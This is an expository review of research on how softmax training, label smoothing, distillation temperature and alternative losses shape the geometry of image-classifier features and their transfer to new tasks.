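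In one test, pushing classes toward right angles improved a network's ability to recognise classes it had never trained on from a single labelled example of each. Adding the orthogonality loss to an existing method raised accuracy from 71.45 to 73.02 percent on classes from CIFAR-100 and from 62.02 to 63.10 percent on classes from ImageNet. These gains are small, and they come from the people who proposed the loss. Still, accuracy should have fallen if right angles between the training classes had removed the information the network needed to tell new classes apart.

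### The same classifier with different angles

All these measurements assume that the angle between two classes is informative about how the network treats them. In *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, Nielsen (2026) argued that the angle between class weight vectors is not. Nielsen and Grivas (2026) extended the argument in an ICML workshop paper, *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*.

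A classifier with two classes might have the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), whose cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Subtracting (0.5, 0.5) from the original vectors instead gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), whose cosine is −1.

None of this changes the predicted probabilities. For an image with features (2, 1), the three versions have logits (2, 1), (11, 10) and (0.5, −0.5). The difference is always 1, and the softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 each time. In general, adding a vector v to every class weight vector adds the same number, v · h, to every logit.

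Nielsen proved that for any two classes in any softmax classifier, some equivalent classifier has a cosine of exactly 1 between their weight vectors, and another has a cosine of exactly −1. Adding w_1 − 2w_2 to every weight vector turns w_1 and w_2 into 2(w_1 − w_2) and w_1 − w_2, which point the same way. Subtracting the midpoint of w_1 and w_2 from every weight vector instead leaves these two pointing in opposite directions.

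Centring the weight vectors removes this freedom, as Nielsen acknowledges, but she shows that two classes with a low cosine can still both have high probability on the same image. Suppose the weight vectors are (3, 1) for cat, (−3, 1) for dog and (0, −2) for truck, which are already centred because they add up to zero. The cosine is −0.8 between cat and dog and −0.32 between cat and truck, so by this measure cat is closer to truck than to dog. Yet an image with features (0, 2) gets a probability of 0.499 for cat, 0.499 for dog and 0.001 for truck. If most photographs of animals have features near that point, the classifier will usually split nearly all the probability between cat and dog. The cosine does not reflect this because it does not depend on where the features are. Nielsen found that giving all the weight vectors the same length does not solve the problem either.

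A softmax classifier ranks cat above dog on an image with features h when (w_cat − w_dog) · h is positive, so the differences between weight vectors matter more than the vectors themselves. Nielsen and Grivas prove that the cosines between all these differences determine which rankings of the classes the classifier can produce, while the cosines between the weight vectors do not. For example, suppose two classes have weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). A third class has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them whether its weight vector is (1, 1) or (0.5, 0.5). With (1, 1), it has the highest logit on an image with features (1, 1), but with (0.5, 0.5), its logit is always the average of the other two, so it can never be the highest.

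Centring leaves another freedom in place. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, points out that a network can apply any invertible linear map A to its features h and undo it in the weights that follow. The features become Ah and each weight vector w_k becomes A⁻ᵀw_k. Every logit stays the same, but lengths and angles can change a great deal.

Place the features of cat, dog and truck at (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1), with weight vectors equal to the features. This is a regular simplex with 120 degrees between every pair. Now divide the first coordinate of the features by 3 and multiply the first coordinate of the weight vectors by 3. The angles become:

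| Pair | Original features and weights | New features | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 120° | 60° | 158° |
| Cat and truck | 120° | 150° | 101° |
| Dog and truck | 120° | 150° | 101° |

Cats and dogs are similar in the new features, but the new weights make cats more similar to trucks than to dogs. The classifier is still the same, and its logits for dog and truck on a cat image are still −0.5 each.

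If K centred class means span K − 1 dimensions, as they usually can in an image classifier, an invertible linear map can also turn them into a regular simplex. Nearly any such classifier therefore has an equivalent version in which the class means are equally spaced and another in which the means for cat and dog nearly coincide.

A real network may not be able to reach all of these versions. Features that come straight out of a ReLU cannot be negative, which rules out many linear maps. However, a plain feedforward network can still multiply any single feature by a positive number and divide the matching weights by the same number, which is enough to change the angles.

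### What weight decay and centring select

These versions are not equally likely to result from training, which is easiest to show for shifts of the weight vectors. Weight decay penalises their total squared length, which is 2 for the original pair (1, 0) and (0, 1), 50 after adding (3, 3) and 1 after subtracting (0.5, 0.5). Among shifted versions, the penalty is always lowest when the weight vectors average to zero, so weight decay favours the version that centring gives.

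Even without a penalty, plain gradient descent never moves the average of the weight vectors. The gradient for w_k is (p_k − y_k)h, and the probabilities and the targets each sum to 1, so the gradients for all the weight vectors add up to zero. If the weights start out small and random, their average starts near zero and stays there. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each coordinate separately, do not keep the average exactly fixed.

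The measurements of Papyan, Han and Donoho support this. They centred the class means but not the class weight vectors, so a shift can change the cosines they measured between weight vectors. These cosines still approached −1/(K − 1), and the weight vectors' lengths became more equal. K vectors of equal length with that cosine between every pair must add up to zero, so the weights were becoming centred during training.

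For linear maps the reply needs a stronger assumption, namely that training penalises the squared lengths of both the features and the weight vectors. In the cat, dog and truck example, these squared lengths add up to 6 for the regular simplex and about 16.7 for the stretched version, so the simplex has the lower penalty. More generally, if the features and the weight vectors both span the whole space, this penalty selects one version up to rotation, and rotations do not change angles. At that version, stretching the features in any direction increases the penalty on features by as much as it reduces the penalty on weights.

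But ordinary weight decay limits the features only indirectly, and E and Wojtowytsch doubt that this is equivalent to limiting them directly. If it acts as a different penalty, training may select a solution with different angles, though the probabilities could be identical.

Another solution is to fix the vectors' lengths during training. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus showed that rescaling coordinates can make cosines arbitrary in a family of models common in recommendation systems. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* accepts their result but argues that the freedom to rescale disappears when all vectors must have length 1. This makes the cosine well defined, but it doesn't answer Nielsen's other point, that a well-defined cosine may still be a poor guide to the probabilities.

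So the reply restores only some of the meaning of measured angles. The convergence toward equal angles is a real regularity of training, and the objection does not explain it away. Researchers can reasonably compare angles at different times in one training run, or between networks with the same design and penalties. The angles also matter directly to anyone who compares images by the cosine between their features, because that person uses the network as trained, even though an equivalent classifier would give other cosines.

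Equal angles alone cannot show that the relations between classes are gone, because an invertible linear map can create equal spacing without removing any information. A linear probe can undo such a map, just as the final layer does, and recover any relations it could recover before. Probes are therefore a better test than angles of whether the relations have been erased.

Comparing logits is another test for collapse, and it does not depend on the choice of version. In a fully collapsed network, a training photograph of a cat gets the same logit for dog as for truck. If the dog logit is consistently higher, the network has not fully collapsed, whatever the angles are.

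### Networks with nearly the same outputs

In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) give a theorem about two softmax models that assign identical probabilities on every input. If the features and the differences between weight vectors span the whole feature space, the two models' features are the same up to an invertible linear map. If the models have spare dimensions, so that this condition fails, their features can differ by more than a linear map.

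A language model can meet that condition because it has far more words than dimensions. ResNet-50 on ImageNet cannot, because the differences between its 1,000 weight vectors span at most 999 of its 2,048 dimensions. That leaves at least 1,049 directions that do not affect any probability. Two networks could therefore give identical outputs even if only one used these directions to record how much each cat looks like a dog. The more strongly training penalises long features, the more it discourages a network from storing information in these directions.

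In practice, two separately trained networks never agree exactly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* (2025) compares ten ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting point. Each was trained for 20,000 steps of 32 images, or about 13 passes through the data. The networks had only two feature dimensions, so the ten classes had to share a circle of directions. Some classes were neighbours in all ten networks, but others changed places. In four networks, the frog class ended up between classes that were neighbours in other networks.

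The researchers suggest that images of some classes are so similar that separating them would hurt performance, while other classes have several equally good positions. This agrees with what Jiang and colleagues found for cat and dog. The order of the classes around the circle is more trustworthy than the size of the angles between them, because an invertible linear map of the plane can change the angles but can only keep or reverse the order.

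With more dimensions, networks can have nearly the same outputs but very different features. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and lowering the cross-entropy against a fixed target lowers this divergence by the same amount. The 2025 paper proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map makes their features similar.

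This is because the divergence gives very little weight to unlikely classes. Suppose one network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.99 for cat, 0.009 for dog and 0.001 for truck, and another gives it 0.99, 0.00999 and 0.00001. The KL divergence from the first to the second is only about 0.004. But the gap between the logits for cat and truck is 4.6 larger in the second network, because truck is a hundred times less likely there. In a confident network, most of what the outputs reveal about similarity between classes is in these tiny probabilities.

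Nielsen and colleagues prove that similar logits do guarantee similar features, up to a linear map. A small KL divergence guarantees this only if no probability falls below some minimum τ, and the guarantee is weak. The average squared distance between the logits can then be as large as

4 (log τ)² / τ

times the divergence. With 1,000 classes, τ cannot be more than 0.001, which makes the factor at least 190,000. A divergence of 0.001 would still allow a squared distance of about 190.

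They also tested whether this matters in practice by training student networks to imitate a teacher network. A linear probe could read certain concepts from the teacher's features, and students trained to match the teacher's logits kept more of these concepts than students trained to minimise the KL divergence. On one image dataset, the probes had extremely low accuracy on a student trained with the KL divergence, even though such students can closely match the teacher's predictions.

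## Label smoothing and the information in wrong-class scores

Knowledge distillation means training a student network to imitate a teacher network. Its success is some of the best evidence that networks trained on one-hot targets keep some of the relations between classes, at least in their outputs.

### What a student learns from wrong answers

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean observed in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) that a classifier gives every wrong class some probability, and that some of these probabilities are far larger than others. A network is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A one-hot label does not rank the wrong classes, so the ranking must come from the images.

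The probabilities that a teacher network gives to wrong classes are often too small to affect a student's loss. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, an image of a handwritten 2 has a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. They therefore raise the softmax temperature for both teacher and student during distillation. At a temperature of 20, the 2 is only twice as likely as the 3, and the 3 is 1.4 times as likely as the 7.

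In a test on MNIST, a large network made 67 errors on the test digits, and a smaller one trained only on the labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74.

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 test 3s (87 percent), and raising its bias for that class increased this to 98.6 percent. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. It could not have learned this from targets that gave every wrong digit the same probability. However, the teacher was trained with strong regularisation and randomly shifted images, so it was not a typical collapsed network.

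Later experiments also suggest that soft targets do more than curb overconfidence. In *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, Frank and Davis (2026) distilled image classifiers at temperatures of up to 40. At a temperature of 10, the teachers' probabilities were almost uniform, and those of the lowest-ranked classes differed by less than 0.0001. Yet students did worse when Frank and Davis shuffled these probabilities among the classes or made them equal.

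### Why smoothing favours equal wrong scores

Label smoothing gives all the wrong classes the same small probability in the target. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, write the smoothed target as

y_k^LS = (1 − α) y_k + α/K

where y_k is the one-hot target and α sets the amount of smoothing. With three classes and α = 0.1, the target for a photograph of a cat is 0.933 for cat and 0.033 each for dog and truck. Smoothing often improves accuracy slightly and makes networks less overconfident.

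Suppose a network gives the photograph a probability of 0.80 for cat. The one-hot loss is 0.22 whether the remaining 0.20 is split unevenly, with 0.19 for dog and 0.01 for truck, or evenly, with 0.10 for each. The smoothed loss is 0.42 for the uneven split and 0.36 for the even one. The smoothed loss is lowest when the probabilities equal the smoothed target, which requires all the wrong logits to be equal and the correct logit to be higher by a fixed amount, 3.3 in this example.

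Müller and colleagues translate this into distances. The squared distance between the features and a class weight vector is

‖h − w_k‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 w_k · h + ‖w_k‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and the last is roughly the same if the weight vectors have similar lengths. So if the wrong logits are equal, the features are about equally far from the weight vectors of all the wrong classes. The features of every cat photograph then have to be about as far from w_dog as from w_truck, even if the cat looks rather like a dog.

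### Poodles and tench

To see this effect in trained networks, Müller and colleagues picked three classes and projected the features of their images onto the plane through the three classes' weight vectors. On CIFAR-10, the features of airplanes, automobiles and birds formed broad clusters after training with one-hot labels, but tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle after training with label smoothing (α = 0.1).

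"When Does Label Smoothing Help?" compared two similar ImageNet classes, toy poodle and miniature poodle, with a very different one, tench, which is a fish. With one-hot targets, the two poodle clusters lay close together, and the poodle images varied continuously in their distance from the tench cluster. With smoothing, the poodle images lay along an arc, all about equally far from the tench cluster. Smoothing had "virtually erased" the information about how much a particular poodle resembled a tench. The difference did not show up in accuracy, which was 80.9 percent for both networks.

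The two breeds remained hard to separate in both pictures, even on training images. Smoothing had removed much of the variation among individual poodles but had not spaced the three classes equally. Each picture is a projection onto one plane, so it cannot show whether the features still contained that information in other directions.

### Better teachers, worse students

Müller and colleagues first noticed a problem when they tried to repeat the MNIST experiment of Hinton and colleagues. These are their test errors, in percent:

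| Teacher's training | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot targets with dropout | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Label smoothing without dropout | 0.59 | 0.91 |

The smoothed teacher was more accurate, but its student was worse. Two things changed at once in this comparison, because dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is also a form of regularisation.

A second experiment, on CIFAR-10, avoided that problem. Müller and colleagues distilled a ResNet-56 into AlexNet, an older and less accurate image classifier. More smoothing made the teacher more accurate, up to α = 0.6. But students of smoothed teachers did no better, and sometimes worse, than an AlexNet trained on smoothed labels without a teacher. Students of the one-hot teacher beat that baseline at every temperature tested.

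They also estimated how much the logits reveal about which training image the network received. They took 300 airplanes and 300 dogs, applied random crops and flips, and recorded the difference between the airplane and dog logits. The mutual information between this difference and the image's identity measures how much the difference narrows down which of the 600 images was used. Its maximum is log 600, or about 6.4. If each class collapses to a single point, the mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69, which is only enough to identify the class.

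The estimate rose quickly early in training and then fell slowly, especially with smoothing. Late in training it was only slightly above log 2. It covers only the difference between two logits and assumes that the variation from crops and flips is normally distributed. Other logits, or directions that the final layer does not use, could contain more information.

These experiments show that label smoothing erases more information than plain cross-entropy with one-hot labels does, so they are poor support for the claim that ordinary softmax training discards the relations between classes. However, the estimated information also fell in the one-hot network, so ordinary training does lose some.

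### The same ideal arrangement, reached at different speeds

Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, solved the free-feature model for both kinds of target, with penalties of strength λ_W on the weights and λ_H on the features. The optimum is a regular simplex in both cases, and only its size differs. For K classes with n examples each, the correct logit exceeds every wrong one by

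log(K / (K√(n λ_W λ_H) + α) − K + 1)

as long as the penalty term and α add up to less than 1. Setting α to zero gives the one-hot case. Smoothing therefore changes the optimum in the same way as a heavier penalty. With ten classes of 5,000 images and both penalties at 0.0001, the gap is 4.9 for one-hot targets and 4.3 for α = 0.05. With no penalty at all, the gap is infinite for one-hot targets but only 5.3 with smoothing.

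In practice, the two losses gave different results when Guo and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 for 800 epochs, long enough to reach the terminal phase. With smoothing, the variation inside classes shrank faster and ended up smaller than without it, and the networks came closer to a regular simplex. Among networks with the same amount of variation inside classes, those trained with smoothing were still closer to the simplex.

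Their explanation is that smoothing favours equal wrong logits, while one-hot targets do not constrain the differences between them. This holds for the loss on one example when the probability of the correct class is fixed, but the gradients of both losses push unequal wrong logits together. The gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus the target. On a cat photograph, dog and truck have the same target, so the difference between their gradients, which closes the gap between their logits, is p_dog − p_truck under both losses.

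With one-hot targets, this force fades as the network becomes confident. Suppose dog remains nineteen times as likely as truck. Once the one-hot network gives the photograph 0.9998 for cat, 0.00019 for dog and 0.00001 for truck, the force is only 0.00018. A smoothed target with α = 0.1 assigns a total of 0.067 to the two wrong classes. If the network matches that total but keeps the 19-to-1 ratio, it gives dog 0.063 and truck 0.003, and the force is 0.06, more than 300 times as strong.

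Guo and colleagues also proved that if either the features or the weights stay fixed, smoothing reduces the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the loss near the optimum. A lower ratio usually lets gradient descent converge faster. A network trained on one-hot labels can thus have the same ideal arrangement as one trained on smoothed labels and still be much further from it when training stops.

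### Does smoothing always harm distillation?

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, argued that the two are compatible. They distilled two ResNet-50 teachers of almost equal accuracy on ImageNet, one trained with label smoothing and the other with one-hot labels, at a temperature of 1. A ResNet-18 student reached 71.8 percent with the smoothed teacher and 71.4 percent with the one-hot teacher. They agreed that smoothing removes variation within classes, but found that it also moves similar classes, such as two kinds of poodle, further apart, which may help a student with the hardest distinctions. When they averaged the smoothed teacher's probabilities over all images of a class, the averages still showed the relations between classes.

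Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, attribute the disagreement to temperature. They distilled ResNet-50 teachers on ImageNet, with α = 0.1 for the smoothed one. The students' accuracies, in percent, were:

| Student | Temperature | One-hot teacher | Smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
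| ResNet-18 | 2 | 71.3 | 68.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 69.6 | 66.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 64 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 76.5 | 77.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 76.2 | 76.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 64 | 74.3 | 74.6 |

For the smaller student, a smoothed teacher did no harm at a temperature of 1 but was clearly harmful at 2 and 3. This fits the MNIST experiment of Müller and colleagues, who trained the student to match the teacher's logits directly, which is equivalent to using a high temperature. But temperature cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger student did slightly better with the smoothed teacher even at temperatures of 3 and 64, and Müller and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for the smoothed teachers in their CIFAR-10 experiment.

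Chandrasegaran and colleagues also averaged the smoothed teacher's probabilities over 1,300 training photographs of standard poodles. Miniature poodle and toy poodle still had higher probabilities than unrelated classes, so smoothing had not made all the wrong classes equal, even on training images. At higher temperatures, these remaining similarities drew the student's features for similar classes together, which undid the extra separation that Shen and colleagues had found.

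Perhaps a teacher trained with label smoothing keeps the relation between two breeds but loses the differences between individual dogs. Its student would then learn that every standard poodle looks somewhat like a miniature poodle, but not which ones look most like one. At a high temperature, that could blur the two classes without helping the student tell them apart.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

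More recent work confirms that smoothing tightens classes. In *MaxSup* (2025), Zhou, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and found that smoothing reduced a measure of the spread within classes from 0.311 to 0.263 on training images. They did not test distillation. *Enriching Knowledge Distillation with Intra-Class Contrastive Learning* (2025) treats tight classes as a problem for distillation in general, and trains the teacher with an added loss that keeps images of the same class further apart.

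Frank and Davis used smoothed labels (α = 0.1) for all their fine-tuned teachers, yet temperatures of 10 or more often worked best. This complicates the advice of Chandrasegaran and colleagues to use a temperature of 1 with smoothed teachers. On CIFAR-100, for example, a ResNet-18 student with a ResNet-50 teacher reached 84.2 percent at a temperature of 1 and 85.0 percent at 20. The teachers were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned only briefly on the new task, while the students trained for hundreds of epochs.

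Longer fine-tuning made the teachers' probabilities for the wrong classes more uniform and their students less accurate. Frank and Davis think the teachers were unlearning relations between classes that they had picked up from ImageNet. This would be expected if collapse erases relations gradually, but label smoothing also favours uniform wrong-class probabilities. The experiment had no teachers trained on one-hot labels for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of smoothing from that of longer training.

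Some recent papers blame ordinary one-hot training as well. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) warns that it often makes teachers so overconfident that relations between classes disappear from their soft targets, even after a rise in temperature. *Discovering and Preserving Category Correlation Knowledge via Adaptive Reciprocal Knowledge Distillation* (2026) offers a short proof. It multiplies the probabilities of every pair of different classes and adds up the products. The total is

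Σ_{a≠b} p_a p_b = 1 − Σ_a p_a²

which tends to zero as the largest probability approaches 1.

The proof is correct, but it concerns the size of the wrong-class probabilities, not their ratios. Suppose the classifier gives the cat photograph probabilities of 0.9998 for cat, 0.00019 for dog and 0.00001 for truck. The two wrong-class probabilities total only 0.0002, yet dog is still nineteen times as likely as truck. A student trained at a temperature of 1 would hardly learn this difference, but at a temperature of 10 the three probabilities become about 0.57, 0.24 and 0.18.

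## Nine losses compared on ImageNet

Label smoothing is one of many changes to the loss that make image classifiers more accurate. If tightening classes removes useful information from a network, other losses that tighten them should remove it too. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the broadest test of this in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses. Then they froze the networks and trained linear probes on the penultimate-layer features to classify images from eight other datasets, where most of the classes were new to the networks.

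These are the nine losses:

- Softmax cross-entropy is the ordinary loss with one-hot targets.
- Label smoothing gives the wrong classes a little of the target's probability.
- Dropout sets randomly chosen features to zero before the final layer during training.
- Extra final-layer decay penalises long class weight vectors more than the network's other weights.
- The logit penalty adds a multiple of the squared length of the logit vector.
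- Logit normalisation rescales every logit vector to the same length before the softmax.
- Cosine softmax fixes the lengths of the features and class weight vectors at 1, so each logit is a cosine divided by a temperature, plus a bias.
- Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.
- Squared error pulls the correct logit toward a fixed value (60 in this experiment) and the others toward zero.

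### Better on ImageNet, worse elsewhere

The table gives accuracies in percent. The last column gives class separation, which measures how tight the classes are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Loss | ImageNet | Stanford Cars (probe) | Mean of eight datasets (probe) | Class separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 60.3 | 76.0 | 0.349 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 54.8 | 74.3 | 0.420 |
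| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 56.1 | 74.6 | 0.427 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 54.7 | 74.2 | 0.461 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 45.4 | 69.9 | 0.517 |
| Extra final-layer decay | 77.7 | 50.3 | 72.4 | 0.572 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 48.3 | 70.6 | 0.601 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 36.7 | 65.8 | 0.641 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 15.3 | 48.3 | 0.845 |

Every alternative except squared error was significantly more accurate than ordinary cross-entropy on ImageNet, by 0.5 to 0.9 points. Ordinary cross-entropy had the highest average accuracy on the other datasets. The gap is largest on Stanford Cars, which has 196 models of car, none of them an ImageNet class. The accuracies of squared error and ordinary cross-entropy differed by 45 points on that dataset, though they were almost equal on ImageNet.

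Kornblith and colleagues also tried a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image using the labels of the training images with the most similar features. This is closer to how people use these features to compare images. Softmax cross-entropy did best on five of the eight datasets, and label smoothing did best on the other three.

The exception among the linear probes was Oxford-IIIT Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, where label smoothing reached 92.9 percent and softmax cross-entropy 92.0. Of its 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes. Translating an ImageNet classifier's predictions into breeds gives 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 4.0 percent when the same is done for the cars. Tight classes seem to help when the new task has the same classes as the old one.

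In another experiment that supports this, Kornblith and colleagues trained a new final layer for the original 1,000 classes, using only 40,000 images that the networks had not seen. This time the features from ordinary cross-entropy did worst, and those with high class separation did much better. The researchers describe the high-separation features as "overfit" to the classes rather than to the training images.

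The main results also held for Inception v3, an image classifier with a different design. On chest X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet photographs, features from ordinary cross-entropy were significantly better than those from every other loss at detecting four of five conditions, and tied for best on the fifth.

### What class separation measures

The class-separation index compares distances within classes to distances overall:

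R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

The distance between two images is one minus the cosine between their features. d_within is the average distance between images of the same class, and d_total is the average over pairs from the whole dataset, with every class counting equally. The index is 1 if all the images of each class have features in the same direction and the classes differ. It is close to 0 if images of the same class are, on average, as far apart as images from the dataset as a whole. d_within was 65 percent of d_total with softmax cross-entropy and about 15 percent with squared error.

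The index does not measure whether the classes are equally spaced. For example, cat, dog, truck and ship could form a regular simplex, with a cosine of −1/3 between every pair. Or the cosine could be 0.5 between cat and dog and between truck and ship, and −0.75 between any animal and any vehicle. If the average distance within classes is 0.6 in both arrangements, the index is 0.4 in both, although only the second shows which classes are related.

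Kornblith and colleagues measured spacing separately, using the standard deviation of the cosines between centred class means, which is zero for a regular simplex. Softmax cross-entropy spaced the classes less evenly than any other loss, with a standard deviation of 0.119, compared with 0.096 for label smoothing, 0.045 for cosine softmax and 0.011 for squared error. If the spacing were otherwise equal, each of the 1,000 classes would need a cosine of 0.5 with roughly fifty others to produce a standard deviation of 0.119. The standard deviation alone does not show whether the close pairs are the ones a person would call similar.

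These networks had not reached the terminal phase that Papyan, Han and Donoho studied. Training stopped when each network's accuracy on held-out images was highest, and at that point the softmax networks classified 93.6 percent of their training images correctly. In the one softmax run that Kornblith and colleagues followed throughout, class separation peaked at epoch 32 and then fell. With every other loss, it was highest at the end. Softmax training that stops at the best held-out accuracy therefore does not steadily tighten the classes.

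### Changing only the temperature

Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93. This correlation alone cannot show that tight classes cause poor transfer, because the losses differ in other ways too. For example, 92.8 percent of the penultimate-layer features were non-zero with softmax cross-entropy, compared with less than 25 percent with cosine softmax, logit normalisation or squared error.

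Kornblith and colleagues therefore also trained networks with cosine softmax at different temperatures, so that the loss was otherwise the same:

| Temperature | ImageNet | Stanford Cars (probe) | Mean of eight datasets (probe) | Class separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 62.9 | 76.0 | 0.236 |
| 0.02 | 77.0 | 58.5 | 74.9 | 0.358 |
| 0.05 | 77.6 | 38.6 | 67.0 | 0.634 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 25.7 | 58.9 | 0.770 |

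Raising the temperature tightens the classes because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Suppose an image's features have a cosine of zero with every wrong class's weight vector, and the biases are equal. For the correct class to get a probability of 99 percent among 1,000 classes, its logit must be about 11.5 higher than the others. At a temperature of 0.01, a cosine of 0.12 with the correct weight vector is enough. A temperature of 0.08 requires a cosine of 0.92, so the features of all images in a class must point in nearly the same direction.

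When the temperature of cosine softmax rose from 0.05 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, but transfer accuracy fell by eight points. This makes tightness itself a more likely cause of the poor transfer. Ordinary cross-entropy does not produce the loosest classes possible, since cosine softmax at a temperature of 0.01 had lower class separation. But at that temperature, cosine softmax transferred no better on average than ordinary cross-entropy and was two points less accurate on ImageNet.

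### Only the last layers differ

Kornblith and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to find which layers the losses affect. CKA compares how two layers arrange the same images. For each layer, it tabulates the dot products between the centred features of every pair of images. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors. Rotating a layer's features or multiplying them all by the same number does not change CKA.

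The comparison covered 18 networks, two for each loss, on the ImageNet validation images. Corresponding layers were very similar whatever the loss until about the thirteenth of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, where consistent differences began to appear.

Stretching some directions more than others changes CKA, even though a linear probe could undo the stretching. Low CKA between two penultimate layers is therefore not evidence that either has lost information. The poor transfer accuracies are better evidence of a loss, but they are not proof. The probes were trained with a penalty on large weights, often on few images, so they could have missed variation that was present but very small.

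Fine-tuning, which continues training all the layers on the new dataset, removes most of the gap. Average accuracy on the eight datasets was then between 85.1 and 86.4 percent for all nine losses, with softmax cross-entropy at 86.2. On Stanford Cars, squared error reached 91.4 percent and softmax cross-entropy 91.3. The largest remaining gap was on SUN397, a scene dataset, where softmax cross-entropy reached 63.4 percent and cosine softmax 56.9.

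The likely reason is that fine-tuning changes the late layers most, and the losses differ in those layers. The earlier layers are similar for every loss, so fine-tuning can build new late layers from them. A loss can therefore make a distinction hard to read from the penultimate layer without removing it from the rest of the network.

### How far this counts against cross-entropy

The experiment supports the general worry that training that pulls the images of each class closer together tends to make features less useful for anything except those classes. However, softmax cross-entropy with one-hot targets pulled them together less than any of the other eight losses, and its features transferred best. These results contradict the claim that the standard loss is especially destructive.

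The experiment is also more informative about variation within classes than about relations between them. To tell two models of car apart, a probe needs differences that ImageNet's labels don't record, and it can tell the models apart whether or not the class means for cat and dog are close.

*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that helps explain which new classes are hard to separate. It analyses a two-layer network after one training step with squared error. In this network, two new classes end up far apart if they resemble different training classes. If both resemble the same training class, as two car models might, they end up closer together the stronger the resemblance. The network is far simpler than ResNet-50, but in most of the paper's experiments with real photographs, new classes also formed better clusters when they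 came from the same domain as the training classes.

### The trade-off in 2025 and 2026

In *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning*, Li, Xiao and Shen (2025) proved that sigmoid cross-entropy also has a regular simplex as its optimum in the free-feature model. In their experiments, it produced tighter and better-separated classes than softmax cross-entropy. This agrees with the class separations that Kornblith and colleagues measured, but Li, Xiao and Shen consider tighter, better-separated classes an advantage.

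Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions*, extended this work to ResNets and vision transformers whose features and class weight vectors have a fixed length. With a multiplier of 64 (a temperature of about 0.016), the networks classified every training image correctly, but the features within each class stayed comparatively spread out. Moderate multipliers clustered them more tightly. Temperature therefore also matters in vision transformers, a newer architecture.

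Whether tight classes are desirable depends partly on the task. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found that they help a network notice that an image belongs to none of its classes, but make it harder to classify such images with a probe. They trained three kinds of network on 100 ImageNet classes and compared a weakly collapsed layer with a more strongly collapsed one closer to the output. These are the average probe errors on eight other datasets, in percent:

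| Network | Weaker collapse | Stronger collapse |
|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 41.9 | 66.4 |
| ResNet18 | 47.7 | 63.1 |
| ViT-Tiny (a small vision transformer) | 52.6 | 63.5 |

The two layers differ in depth as well as in collapse. Harun and colleagues' method for limiting collapse reduced the error by 7.7 points for VGG17 but by less than 0.1 for the transformer, compared with an ordinary network. They also found that cross-entropy transferred 17.7 points better than squared error, which is consistent with the earlier ImageNet result.

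*A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) tested ResNet-50 networks trained with a loss that directly compares pairs of images. The networks with a moderate amount of variation within classes did best at object detection and at learning new classes from a few examples.

Networks can also transfer poorly without spacing their classes equally. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with unusually small initial logits, which has the same effect as a high temperature. The logits varied in only about 128 directions, compared with 947 in the ordinary network. On images from a different dataset, a probe on the last layer fell 22 percent short of a probe on the best layer, compared with 5 percent in the ordinary network. A regular simplex of 1,000 classes needs 999 directions, so the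 network that transferred worse was also further from equal spacing.

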